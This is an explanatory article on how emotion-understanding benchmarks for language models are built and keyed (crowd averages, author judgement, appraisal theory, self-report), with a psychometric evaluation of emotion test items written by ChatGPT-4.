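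Researchers testing still newer models have tended to build new tests. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tests GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on its own framework, FACET, so its results can't be added to the series of STEU scores. Even a small model can now beat the average student on the STEU. In Fang and colleagues' baseline, Qwen3 4B, which can run on an ordinary laptop, answered 73% of the remaining questions correctly. A year earlier, the best of the models with about seven billion parameters in Williams and Rosman's study scored 54% on the full test.

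## How are emotion benchmarks for language models built, and who decides the right answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. An emotion benchmark needs an answer key, just as the STEU does, and a key for emotions is harder to defend than one for arithmetic. Test builders have taken the right answer from four places: the average of a crowd, the judgement of experts (often the test's own authors), a theory of emotion, and the report of the person who had the feeling. (Tests of whole conversations, like the interactive part of *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, can rank replies against one another instead.)

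The answer scored as correct can depend on who supplies the answer key. Suppose a story says only that Nadia's mother-in-law has cancelled a weekend visit. A crowd might choose relief because of stereotypes about mothers-in-law. A counsellor might expect relief mixed with guilt. Appraisal theory predicts relief if Nadia dreaded the visit and sadness if she was looking forward to it, but the story doesn't say which. Nadia herself may report that she was hurt. Only a test scored against Nadia's own report measures cognitive empathy directly. Tests scored against the other answers measure agreement with someone else's idea of what she probably feels, so they are useful only as far as that idea is accurate.

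### The average of a crowd

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU), a test for both people and models. It has 40 short scenarios from school, family and social life. Each scenario lists four plausible emotions, and respondents divide ten points among them according to how strongly the character feels each one. The researchers gave the test to 541 students in China, aged 17 to 30, and used their average answers as the key.

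In one scenario, a model aeroplane crashes a minute after take-off. Its maker inspects it and finds a part she might be able to improve. Suppose a respondent thinks the crash still bothers the maker more than anything else.

| | Expectant | Excited | Joyful | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key (students' average) | 3.56 | 3.09 | 1.78 | 1.57 |
| Respondent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 0.31 | 1.19 | 0.61 | 5.90 |

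The squared differences add up to 8.01, and the square root of that is 2.83. This is the Euclidean distance between the answer and the key, and a smaller distance is better. The SECEU score is the average distance over all 40 scenarios:

$$\text{SECEU score} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{4}(x_{ij}-s_{ij})^2}$$

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of points the respondent gives to emotion *j* in scenario *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the students' average for that emotion. The students' scores had a mean (*M*) of 2.79 and a standard deviation (*SD*) of 0.822, so the respondent in the example did about as well on this scenario as a typical student did on the whole test.

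Wang and colleagues then convert the distance into an "emotional quotient", or EQ, on the same scale as IQ:

$$\text{EQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{M - \text{score}}{SD}$$

Oasst, a small open model from 2023, scored 2.41, which gives an EQ of 100 + 15 × (2.79 − 2.41)/0.822, or 107. GPT-4 scored 1.89, for an EQ of 117, higher than 89% of the students. (The rounded figures give 116.4, so the researchers probably used unrounded ones.) Most of the other models that could complete the test had EQs between 85 and 115, although some needed worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues report each model's best result, while the students took the test once. The models also read the English version, and the norm sample was made up of students in China.

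An EQ on this scale is easy to misread because the distribution of scores was lopsided, and the conversion changes its mean and standard deviation but not its shape. A few students with very large distances raised the mean distance, so the median student scored slightly above 100. An early OpenAI model called Babbage had an EQ of 100 but beat only 44% of the students.

A crowd key depends on the assumption that groups know more about emotions than their members do, because individual errors in different directions cancel out. Errors don't cancel out when most people make the same mistake. For example, if a story mentions in passing that a newly promoted woman has already decided to resign, and most readers miss this and give "proud" the most points, the few who notice it will be further from the key and lose marks. A respondent could reach the maximum EQ of 151 only by matching the students'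 average on every scenario.

Averaging also favours respondents who spread their points evenly, because averages are flatter than most individual answers. If half of a crowd gives an emotion eight points and the other half gives it none, the average is four, which nobody chose. Wang and colleagues print two scenarios with their keys, the aeroplane and one about a woman with an incurable tumour. Someone who ignored both stories and gave every emotion 2.5 points would get distances of 1.69 and 1.12. The average of the two, 1.40, equals the best score that any of the 541 students achieved on the full test, and it converts to an EQ of 125. This shows how a model could get a respectable score with little understanding of the stories, though two scenarios are too few to show that the same approach would work on all 40, since other keys may be more lopsided.

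This weakness also makes the evidence for the test's quality harder to interpret. Cronbach's alpha was .94, which is very high, but people who habitually spread their points will do well across scenarios, and that raises alpha just as a consistent ability would. To check validity, Wang and colleagues gave the test to a human resources professional, a psychometrician and a psychology professor. Each scored higher than at least 73% of the students, and their "average score" was higher than 99% of the students' scores. If the 99% figure comes from averaging the experts' answers before scoring them, the averaging may explain much of the improvement, because it tends to bring any group's answers closer to the crowd's.

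Wang and colleagues also examined whether models reached their scores in the way people do. They measured each model's distance from the key on all 40 scenarios and correlated these distances with the students' average distances. A high correlation means the model did badly on the same scenarios as people. Individual students correlated .20 with the rest of the group on average, with a standard deviation of .17. The researchers took a correlation more than one standard deviation below that average as a sign of a "qualitatively different mechanism".

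| Model | EQ | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 117 | .28 |
| Vicuna | 105 | −.02 |
| Alpaca | 104 | .03 |
| Babbage | 100 | −.12 |
| Koala | 83 | .43 |

Vicuna, Alpaca and Babbage thus scored about as well as people but did poorly on different scenarios, while Koala scored badly but had a response pattern much like people's. The conclusion that some models use a mechanism unlike that of humans is weaker than it sounds. With only 40 scenarios, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about .16, almost as large as the whole spread among the students. The researchers' cut-off would also classify roughly one student in seven as using a mechanism unlike that of humans.

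### The judgement of authors and experts

Some of OpenAI's weakest early models scored at or above the human average on SECEU, which prompted an independent developer to redesign the test. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) keeps the idea of rating four emotions but changes most of the rest.

| SECEU | EQ-Bench | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The key is a crowd average | The author chooses the key | A crowd average may limit how much skill the test can detect |
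| Short descriptions of events | Dialogues full of conflict or tension | Dialogue requires closer reading |
| Four ratings that must add up to 10 | Four separate ratings from 0 to 10 | Small models are bad at sums, and the first ratings restrict the later ones |
| Four plausible emotions | A mix of obvious, subtle and clearly wrong emotions | Similar emotions have no clear order of strength |

Paech's EQ-Bench has 60 questions. In the dialogue for one question, Cecilia tells Brandon, an art critic, that his reviews can shatter lives and that he dissects art like a corpse. Brandon answers that anyone who can't handle criticism is in the wrong industry. The model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon feels at the end, then criticises its own answer and gives revised ratings. Paech totals the scores for the first and revised ratings separately and uses the better total.

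The scoring program rescales the four ratings to add up to 10, so the model doesn't have to do the sum. It then subtracts the differences between the ratings and the key from 10:

$$\text{question score} = 10 - \sum_{j=1}^{4}|x_j - r_j|$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the rescaled rating and *r*ⱼ is the author's rating. In Paech's example, the answer gives 6 for offended, 0 for empathetic, 7 for confident and 7 for dismissive, which rescale to 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. The key is 1, 0, 4 and 5, so the differences add up to 4 and the answer scores 6 out of 10. Giving all four emotions the same rating, which works very well on the two SECEU scenarios, would score only 2 on this question, because the key gives empathetic 0 and puts 9 of the 10 points on confident and dismissive.

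After rescaling, a character who is mildly confident and mildly dismissive gets the same profile as one who is extremely confident and extremely dismissive. Paech accepts this because people use intensity scales so differently, as doctors know from asking patients to rate pain. EQ-Bench therefore tests whether a model gets the balance of emotions right, but not whether it gets their overall strength right, which someone comforting a friend would also need to know.

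The final score runs up to 100, and Paech calibrated it so that random answers should average about zero. In December 2023, the June version of GPT-4 led with 62.5. Claude 2 scored 52.1, Llama 2 70B 51.6 and GPT-3.5 49.2. OpenAI's Curie scored 9.3, although it had scored an EQ of 102 on SECEU. Paech's comparison of the two tests shows some even larger disagreements.

| Model | SECEU EQ | EQ-Bench score |
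|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 117 | 60.7 |
| Oasst | 107 | 7.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 105 | 32.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 103 | 49.5 |
| Koala 13B | 83 | 24.9 |

Across all nine models in that comparison, the two sets of scores correlate at only about .2, even though both tests claim to measure emotion understanding in nearly the same format. The key is only one of several things that differ between them, so this doesn't show that the crowd was wrong and Paech was right. It does mean that "emotionally intelligent" can describe quite different models depending on who built the test. (Paech's main results also list 53.4 for the March version of GPT-4, not 60.7, so differences of a few points mean little.)

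An author's key lets a test reward insights that most people miss, but only if the author has them. Paech acknowledges this limit and expects that, as models improve, their scores will increasingly reflect differences of interpretation. According to the key, for example, Brandon is only slightly offended when someone calls him cold. A reader could reasonably think that his curt reply hides more hurt than that, but would lose points for saying so. Paech had no money to test people, so EQ-Bench has no norm sample and no measure of how many careful readers would accept its key. Paech cites the benchmark's results as support, including a correlation of .97 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A sensible ranking of models is reassuring, but it doesn't show that individual answers in the key are right.

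GPT-4 wrote the dialogues, and Paech chose the reference answers partly to avoid giving OpenAI's models an advantage. Some advantage may remain, since a model could interpret scenes in its own style more easily. Paech suggests that human writers could remove this bias and add emotional depth.

Several authors working together can at least check one another. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 400 multiple-choice questions that the researchers wrote by hand, each in English and Chinese. Half test understanding and half test what the researchers call application. They first asked GPT-4 for scenarios, but these named the emotions and their causes too openly, so the researchers used them only as inspiration.

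An understanding question asks what someone in a story feels and why, and a model has to get both parts right. The 200 questions cover 121 scenarios in four categories: complex emotions, emotional cues, personal beliefs and experiences, and perspective-taking. In one perspective-taking problem, Susan has been looking for work for a long time and starts crying when she gets an offer. Her mother walks in, sees her crying and runs to hug her. The options for what the mother feels are relief, nervousness, anger and delight. The mother doesn't know about the offer, so nervousness is the better answer. The question therefore requires theory of mind, unlike the Alfonso item. Models tended to choose delight because Susan had found a job.

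An application question in EmoBench describes a dilemma and asks for the most effective thing to do or say. Four annotators, all EmoBench authors, each divided one point among the options in steps of a quarter, and the option with the highest average became the answer. The method comes from the expert weights in MacCann and Roberts's STEM, but EmoBench uses the weights only to choose the correct answer, and every other option scores zero.

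The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of .85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is strong evidence that the answer key reflects more than one person's taste. Sabour and colleagues take it to show that the answers are objectively correct, but it is weaker evidence of that. Two of the four annotators had written or revised the question they were judging, and when two options seemed equally good, the researchers rewrote one to make it worse. Eight of the ten authors worked in computer science groups and only two in a neuropsychology laboratory, so "expert" probably overstates the annotators' qualifications.

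Agreement within a small team can hide its members' shared assumptions. In one application question, a friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models typically chose an apology and a promise to improve. Sabour and colleagues prefer gentle humour, such as replying that it was only a game, because they consider an apology too heavy a response to teasing. Many people would agree, but whether a humorous reply is well received depends on the friendship and on local manners, and the benchmark uses the same answer key in both languages.

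The researchers published these results in 2024. The figures are percentages of correct answers, without prompts to reason step by step.

| Model | Understanding, English | Understanding, Chinese | Application, English | Application, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.8 | 54.1 | 75.5 | 73.8 |
| ChatGLM3 66B | 36.1 | 35.4 | 65.5 | 59.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 | 61.4 | 55.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.1 | 13.1 | 55.9 | 50.6 |
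| Llama 2 7B | 11.8 | 8.3 | 50.1 | 39.3 |
| Random guessing | 2.6 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

In English, Llama 2 7B did no better at understanding emotions than always picking the most frequent answer, which would have scored 11.5%. GPT-4 was weakest at perspective-taking, scoring 50% in English compared with 72% for complex emotions. Asking the models to reason step by step rarely helped and made many of the smaller ones worse.

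Sabour and colleagues conclude that understanding emotions is much harder for models than applying that understanding. Much of the difference may come from the scoring, as they partly acknowledge, because an understanding question requires the model to identify both the emotion and its cause. GPT-4 scored 60% on understanding and about 77% on application. If it had got each part of the understanding questions right 77% of the time, independently of the other, it would have got both right about 60% of the time. The two parts are unlikely to be fully independent, since knowing the emotion helps to identify the cause, so GPT-4's accuracy on each part was probably between 60% and 77%.

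The people compared with models on EmoBench were selected for doing well on its questions, which makes the comparison less informative. Sabour and colleagues report that people outperformed every model and that GPT-4 fell short of "the average human". Seventy people signed up, and 48 took part, twelve for each combination of task and language. To qualify, candidates had to answer all six EmoBench screening questions correctly. Someone with GPT-4's 60% accuracy on the understanding questions would pass this screening about one time in twenty. The participants therefore tended to agree with the benchmark's authors about the right answers, and unselected adults would probably score lower on average.

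EmoBench is still in use, but its 2024 results predate all current models. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) builds on its format to generate synthetic training data and tests the trained models on EmoBench. This makes sense if the aim is to improve emotional reasoning, but a gain on the benchmark could also come from learning patterns in its questions. In the example of Susan's mother, a model that has seen many stories in which somebody walks in late may learn to avoid the obvious emotion without keeping track of what each character knows.

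### A theory of emotion

A theoretical key takes its answers from a theory of emotion, not from anyone's opinion of a particular story. The STEU's key is based on Roseman's appraisal theory, in which an emotion depends partly on who or what caused the outcome. An item writer starts from a pattern of evaluation and invents a situation to fit it. If a traveller misses a flight because they overslept, the answer is regret. If a taxi driver forgot the booking, it is anger. If fog closed the road, it is frustration or sadness, depending on whether the traveller can still do something about it. The writer can produce any number of items this way, and anyone who knows the theory can check the key.

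A theory key is also the easiest of the four to criticise, because its assumptions are explicit. For example, not all psychologists use Roseman's seven dimensions. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) starts from five and expands them into 22 ratings. The five are how relevant the event is, how certain it is, whether it fits the person's goals, how much control the person has, and who is accountable. Two such schemes will give the same answer for most simple stories, but they may draw the line between similar emotions, such as relief and joy, in different places. Where they differ, a multiple-choice key based on one scheme marks the other's answer wrong.

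Even with a perfect theory, the item writer has to assume how the character evaluates an event, because a short story usually describes only the event. The STEU's answer of relief depends on Alfonso seeing his supervisor's departure as the end of something bad, which is likely but not certain. The theory predicts a different emotion if he was hoping for a fair hearing from that supervisor before the supervisor left. The nine items that Fang and colleagues dropped from the STEU may have the same weakness.

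A benchmark can keep the strengths of a theory by using it to write the questions and letting people decide the answers. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) contains 1,000 sentences that draw on appraisal theory, and its answer key consists of human judgements, with disagreements settled by adjudication. In its sample sentence, a committee posts its results, and Mina sees that it accepted her application while Evan sees that it rejected his. A model chooses one of five emotions for each of them.

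The five options for Mina are all pleasant emotions, and the five for Evan are all unpleasant. Knowing that acceptance is good news therefore doesn't help a model choose between them. It has to make finer distinctions, which appraisal theories are most useful for explaining and readers are most likely to disagree about. The results still depend on outsiders' judgements, because Mina and Evan are fictional and can't report their own feelings.

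### The person's own report

Psychologists have long tested empathic accuracy by asking the person concerned what they felt. In a typical test, people talk on camera about an important event in their lives, then watch the recording and rate how they felt. Other people watch it too and rate what they think the speaker felt. Observers score higher the closer their ratings are to the speaker's. An observer who picks the emotion most people would feel in that situation will lose marks if this speaker felt something else.

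In *Reading between the lines*, a study at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to language models. They gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of recorded autobiographical stories and compared the models' accuracy with that of 127 students. Some students read the same transcripts, while others watched the original videos and could also use faces, gestures and tone of voice. The models matched or exceeded the students' accuracy from the text alone, both overall and for positive and negative emotions separately.

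This is some of the most direct evidence that models can work out what real people feel. The stories were about actual events, so nobody had designed them around an intended answer, and general knowledge of how people usually react would have been of limited help. The comparison with the video group is especially interesting because those students had more information than the models. Oded and colleagues infer that the words of a story carry enough information for accurate judgements and that people may not make full use of it.

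The researchers describe the models' skill as accurate "emotional appraisal" and reserve the term "empathic accuracy" for the students, because in people this accuracy is often linked to feelings and motivation. That distinction concerns how the answers are produced, which the scores don't measure. The results also apply to a particular kind of material, since people who tell a story for a recording put much of what they felt into words. When a colleague hides their feelings by saying "I'm fine", a model reading the transcript can't hear the tone of voice that reveals them. The comparison group was also narrow, consisting of 127 students at one university who had little reason to try hard to understand a stranger on a screen.

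Sun and colleagues used the same kind of key on a larger scale and with newer models. They recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom to describe 1,000 recent emotional events in about 95 words each. The writers explained how they had seen the event, gave the 22 appraisal ratings, rated the intensity of their positive and negative feelings, and chose as many emotion labels as they wanted. Five other people then read each of 500 stories and answered the same questions from the writer's point of view.

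Sun and colleagues compare two lists of emotions using the F1 score, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, if the writer chose proud, relieved, grateful and hopeful, and the reader chose only proud and relieved, both of the reader's choices are right but half of the writer's list is missing, so F1 is .67. The table gives the average F1 per story and the typical error (0 is perfect) in judging how strong the feelings were.

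| | Positive emotions, F1 | Negative emotions, F1 | Positive intensity, error | Negative intensity, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | .62 | .56 | .26 | .32 |
| GPT-5.2 | .56 | .63 | .21 | .25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .49 | .64 | .21 | .24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .45 | .60 | .25 | .25 |

The models were better than individual readers at identifying negative emotions and judging intensity, but worse at identifying positive emotions, often missing hope, gratitude and inspiration. But this weakness depends on how one calculates F1. When Sun and colleagues pooled the labels from all stories instead of averaging story by story, Claude scored .54 and the human readers .53.

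The human readers' results also matter for the other three keys. The readers tried to work out what the writer felt, but their lists overlapped only moderately with the writers' own. Compared with the writers, they named fewer emotions, rated negative feelings as slightly weaker and tended to see events as more urgent. They also chose lonely, panicked, guilty and confused more often. Averaging several readers' answers would remove some of the noise but not the errors they share, so a benchmark with a crowd key would score those errors as correct.

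Averaging may also explain part of the models' lead. The error measure gives large misses extra weight, so moderate guesses close to what people usually feel tend to score better. A model that has learned typical reactions from a huge amount of text is closer to the average of many readers than to any single one. Sun and colleagues compared the models with individual readers, but the average of the five readers for each story would be a harder test.

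The study's evidence on explanations is mixed. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models fall short at reasoning about how the writers saw events, but they base this partly on automatic measures of how closely an explanation's wording matches the writer's own. The differences on these measures were tiny (on one, people scored .875 and Claude .872). Human evaluators who checked a sample of 100 stories judged 57% of Claude's explanations consistent with the writer's, compared with 45% of the human readers'. They picked a human reader's explanation as the best about as often as Claude's.

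Using the person's own report has problems too. People forget, choose the wrong word for a feeling or leave out the embarrassing part, and if the report is wrong, the test marks an accurate inference as an error. The story may also omit what a reader needs to infer the emotion. When Sun and colleagues gave the models the writers' explanations of how they had seen the event, every model predicted the appraisal ratings better, although their lists of emotions mostly did not improve significantly. GPT-4o had also interviewed the writers and assembled their answers into the stories. The writers checked and corrected the text, but the models were still reading accounts that another language model had helped to produce.

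## Can a language model write valid test items?

ChatGPT-4 answered the five emotion tests and also wrote new versions of them, with answer keys, for Schlegel and colleagues. The researchers gave both the new and original versions to 467 adults online. They saw writing a test as a stricter check of a model's knowledge than answering one. To write an item like Alfonso's, a model has to invent a situation in which relief is the correct answer and joy is not. A model could still copy an old item, so the researchers checked for copying.

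### How ChatGPT-4 wrote the tests

For each test, the researchers took ChatGPT-4's first attempt and gave it the correct answers to the questions it had missed. They then asked it to write new items, with correct answers, based on the ones it had just solved. It wrote as many items as the original test contained for the GEMOK-Blends (20), GECo Regulation (28) and GECo Management (20). For the other two tests, it wrote as many as the short forms contain, the STEU-B (19) and the STEM-B (18), for a total of 105 items.

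The researchers wanted to generate each test from a single prompt, so they reworded the prompt until the items met the formal requirements of the original test, such as having the right emotions in the stories or the right strategies among the answer options. These checks did not cover whether the answers were correct. A person's score on a new test therefore shows how often they agree with ChatGPT-4, and a low average can mean either that the questions are hard or that the answer key is wrong. For the benchmark in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, by contrast, experts rewrote items that OpenAI's o3 had drafted and corrected the answers where necessary.

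### Were the scenarios new?

To find out whether ChatGPT-4 had just paraphrased the original scenarios, Schlegel and colleagues paired every new scenario with every original from the same test, which gave 3,174 pairs. Each of 434 British and American adults rated about 50 pairs from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar), so every pair received six to eight ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair, then took the highest average for each new scenario.

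For 92 of ChatGPT-4's 105 scenarios (88%), the closest match in the original tests had a similarity rating below 5. The highest rating, 6.7, went to a story about losing a promotion to a less experienced colleague. In the original, a colleague is promoted and becomes the respondent's supervisor. These situations still differ, and the researchers reasonably conclude that ChatGPT-4 did more than paraphrase. However, the 88% depends on the cut-off. For 32 of the 92 scenarios, the closest match was rated between 4.1 and 5, so only 57% of all scenarios would count as new with a cut-off at the middle of the scale. The comparison also covered only the original tests, and ChatGPT-4 may have borrowed from other texts.

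The published examples have a different weakness. Unlike the Alfonso item, they state the character's emotion, so the reader only has to find the closest word for it. In one new STEU item, Chris "felt a wave of contentment" as he looked at his finished artwork, and in another, Olivia feels "a sense of fulfillment" on seeing the children she has helped. GPT-4's drafts for EmoBench had the same fault.

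### Equal on average

Schlegel and colleagues tried out each new test in a separate online study of 90 to 97 people. Participants took the original and the new version in random order, without knowing that a model had written one of them. They rated every item for clarity and realism and grouped the scenarios by content. They finished with a vocabulary test and a second emotion test.

| Test | People | Original, mean score | New version, mean score | Difference in standard deviations |
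|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM-B | 90 | .69 | .93 | 1.80 easier |
| STEU-B | 94 | .63 | .62 | 0.12 harder |
| GEMOK-Blends | 91 | .68 | .47 | 1.31 harder |
| GECo Regulation | 95 | .54 | .65 | 0.76 easier |
| GECo Management | 97 | .54 | .49 | 0.40 harder |
| All five | 467 | .62 | .63 | 0.06 easier |

An ordinary t test finds no significant difference in difficulty between the two versions of the STEU-B (p = .27), but this doesn't show that they are equally difficult. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the sample was too small or the scores too variable to detect one.

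Equivalence testing separates these two possibilities. Researchers first decide how large a difference would have to be to matter. Schlegel and colleagues chose 0.20 standard deviations in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests. One tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at or below the lower bound, and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper bound:

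$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{d + 0.20}{SE} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{d - 0.20}{SE}$$

Here *d* is the average difference between a person's two scores (original minus new), in standard deviations of that difference, and *SE* is its standard error. If the first value is above about 1.65 and the second is below about −1.65, we can reject both hypotheses, and the difference is probably too small to matter. This is the same as calling the tests equivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the bounds.

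For all 467 people, *d* is −0.057 with a standard error of about 0.046, which gives test statistics of 3.1 against the lower equivalence bound and −5.5 against the upper. The new tests were therefore equivalent to the originals in average difficulty. For the STEU-B alone, the 90% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.29. It includes zero and extends beyond the upper bound, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

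The published statistics don't quite match this procedure. Schlegel and colleagues report a t value of 19.61 for difficulty, which fits bounds of 0.20 on the 0-to-1 score scale, or 20 percentage points, whereas they intended bounds of about four points. Difficulty was equivalent under both sets of bounds. For clarity, they report that equivalence could not be shown, but their t value fits bounds of 0.20 points on a 100-point scale, which almost no pair of tests could meet. With the intended bounds, the pooled clarity ratings were also equivalent.

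A larger problem is that the pooled result doesn't describe any of the tests well. The new STEM-B was 24 percentage points easier than the original and the new GEMOK-Blends was 21 points harder, so these differences almost cancel out. Ignoring direction, the new versions differed from the originals by an average of 12 points. Schlegel and colleagues report the separate results and explain that they planned to test the main hypotheses on the combined sample because the individual studies were too small to detect small effects. But people take these tests individually, and a psychologist who replaced the GEMOK-Blends with ChatGPT-4's version would see scores fall by almost a third.

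The choice of bounds also matters. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* treats four versions of a test as parallel because their response times differed by less than 0.6 standard deviations. By that standard, the new GECo Management test would count as equivalent in difficulty to the original, even though people scored significantly lower on it.

The two most extreme tests failed in different ways. The average person missed about one of the 18 questions on the new STEM-B, and a perfect score was only one standard deviation above the mean, so the test can't distinguish good respondents from excellent ones. For some questions on the new GEMOK-Blends, very few people chose ChatGPT-4's answer. In one of the new stories, Ben watches his son stumble during a piano recital, and his heart "skips a beat" as he remembers his own failures as a musician. The son recovers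 and finishes to applause. The intended emotions are sadness and pride, but a reader could just as well infer alarm followed by relief. In the most similar original story, a father at an ice-skating show smiles widely, wants to jump up and feels like showing off. These cues make joy and pride much easier to identify. People gave the new GEMOK-Blends an average clarity rating of 74 out of 100, compared with 86 for the original.

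Participants found four of the new tests clearer than the originals and the GEMOK-Blends much less clear. The team's summary for general readers, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, describes the new tests as "equally clear and realistic", which is roughly true of the averages.

### How reliable are the old and new tests?

| Test | Cronbach's alpha, original | Cronbach's alpha, new version | Correlation between versions | Expected ceiling |
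|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM-B | .48 | .58 | .35 | .53 |
| STEU-B | .41 | .11 | .42 | .21 |
| GEMOK-Blends | .57 | .43 | .27 | .50 |
| GECo Regulation | .76 | .94 | .74 | .85 |
| GECo Management | .49 | .43 | .42 | .46 |

The new STEU-B has an alpha of .11, which is close to what unrelated questions would produce. The article describes the original test's alpha as significantly higher, but the corrected p-value in its table is .098.

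The new GECo Regulation test has the opposite pattern. Its alpha of .94 may be high just because the items are repetitive. People sorted the new scenarios into fewer piles than the originals (6.3 compared with 7.4). Habit may also raise alpha without making the test a better measure of emotion knowledge, since someone who often blames themselves may keep choosing the self-blaming thought. The new tests seem more consistent overall only because of this one. Their average item-total correlation is .26, compared with .18 for the originals, but without the Regulation test the averages are .13 for the new tests and .16 for the originals.

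The low reliability of the original tests matters more, because researchers already use them. With an alpha of .48 and a standard deviation of .14, two people's STEM-B scores have to differ by about five of the 18 questions before chance is an unlikely explanation. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how long a test must be to reach a given reliability if the added questions are as good as the existing ones. To reach .80, the GEMOK-Blends would need about 60 questions, the STEM-B 78 and the STEU-B about 110. At their present length, these tests are suitable for comparing groups, but not for hiring or assessing individual patients.

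Alpha probably understates the reliability of some of these tests. The two versions of the STEU-B correlated at .42, twice the maximum that their alphas imply. With a sample of 94, chance may explain part of this, but alpha also tends to be too low when a test's items require different pieces of knowledge. For example, someone can consistently understand relief well and regret badly. Ferguson and Austin, in *The factor structures of the STEM and the STEU*, found no interpretable groups of items in either test and recommend using only total scores. Retesting suggests higher reliability. *Emotional intelligence and emotion information processing* cites a retest reliability of .85 for the full STEM, although its own sample had an alpha of only .62 on the short form. *Emotional intelligence* reports an alpha of .85 for the full STEM among 850 Belgian medical students.

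Even on this more favourable reading, a total score combines many separate bits of knowledge, so two models with the same score may understand different emotions. In *Development and Validation of an Ability Measure of Emotion Understanding*, Floman, Brackett and colleagues (2023) write that the weaknesses of existing tests include low reliability, all-or-nothing scoring and samples made up mostly of white, college-educated people. In their own test, test-takers answer questions directly about the themes that define emotions, such as loss for sadness, and get partial credit for related answers. They report that the test has high internal consistency.

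### Do the new tests measure the same thing?

The new versions had an average correlation of .24 with a second emotion test, compared with .32 for the originals. With vocabulary, the averages were .14 and .24. Neither difference was significant, but Schlegel and colleagues could not show equivalence either, this time with bounds of .15 on the correlation. The new version had the lower correlation in nine of the ten separate comparisons and tied in the other.

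The new tests had weaker links with both vocabulary and other emotion tests, which suggests that they contain more noise. A weaker link with vocabulary alone could have meant that they depended less on verbal knowledge. Bad items would add noise, and the researchers suggest that some of the new ones were too easy or too hard to separate stronger respondents from weaker ones.

The old and new versions correlated .46 on average. Schlegel and colleagues call this strong and take it as a sign that the tests measure similar constructs. The versions share only about a fifth of their variance, which is low for two forms of one test, but measurement error keeps the correlation from being much higher. The two versions of GECo Management correlated .42, close to the maximum of .46 that measurement error allows. The two versions of the GEMOK-Blends correlated .27 out of a possible .50, so they probably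 differ in what they measure as well as in difficulty.

### Why the drafts still need human trials

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 is useful for producing a first pool of items but can't replace pilot and validation studies. Their results support both points. A few prompts produced five tests in the right format, mostly with new scenarios, and scores on them were related to scores on the originals. But people's impressions of the items did not predict which tests would work. Participants rated the new STEU-B as clearer and more realistic than the original, yet it had the lowest alpha of all ten tests.

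Pilot data can help turn a poor draft into a usable test. In *Creating a Psychological Test in a Few Seconds*, Krumm, Thiel and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write eleven items about sociability. They needed answers from human respondents to find that the full set fitted the expected statistical model poorly, but that a reduced set of eight fitted acceptably and was about as reliable as a test written by people.

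Unedited items sometimes do well too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models*, gave 443 people 40 items from GPT-4, eight for each of five personality traits. Alphas ranged from .57 to .84, compared with an average of .68 for tests of this type. The compliance items were the weakest, correlating .36 with a compliance questionnaire but .39 with questionnaires about sociability and openness to ideas. Personality items are easier to write than emotion items in one respect, because the writer has to know how a compliant person, for example, would tend to answer, but not which answer is correct.

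A model may write better test items from scratch than by adapting existing ones. In *AI as a Partner in Assessment*, the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0 wrote items on emotion regulation both ways. Experts rated the items, and 93 psychology students and 184 other people took them. The items written from scratch were as good as or better than existing tests, while the adapted ones had some limitations.

Two studies of medical exams tested questions written by language models, one without expert review and one with it. *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* covers 30 unreviewed dentistry questions by Claude. They were easier than the lecturers' questions and worse at separating strong students from weak ones, and in five of them none of the wrong options worked as a plausible alternative. *Psychometric properties and detectability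 of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* covers 24 questions by GPT-4o that experts reviewed before the test. These did not differ significantly from human-written ones in difficulty (.67 and .65) or in how well they separated examinees. With so few questions, though, a rough 90% interval for the difference in difficulty runs from GPT-4o's questions being 8 points harder to their being 12 points easier. The reviewers also barely agreed on which questions were good.

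Newer models may write better drafts, but the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues had seven psychology doctoral students judge whether the situations in 200 items written by ChatGPT-5 were necessary for measuring the intended trait. The items averaged .71 on an index with a maximum of 1, compared with .76 for a small set written by GPT-4.

Some researchers have tried to screen items before any person sees them. *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE* presents software that removes redundant and statistically unstable items. In *The creative psychometric item generator*, Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues (2024) had models answer newly written creativity problems and used the most productive problems as examples for the next round. Such filters can reduce the number of items people have to try out, but models are poor substitutes for human test-takers.

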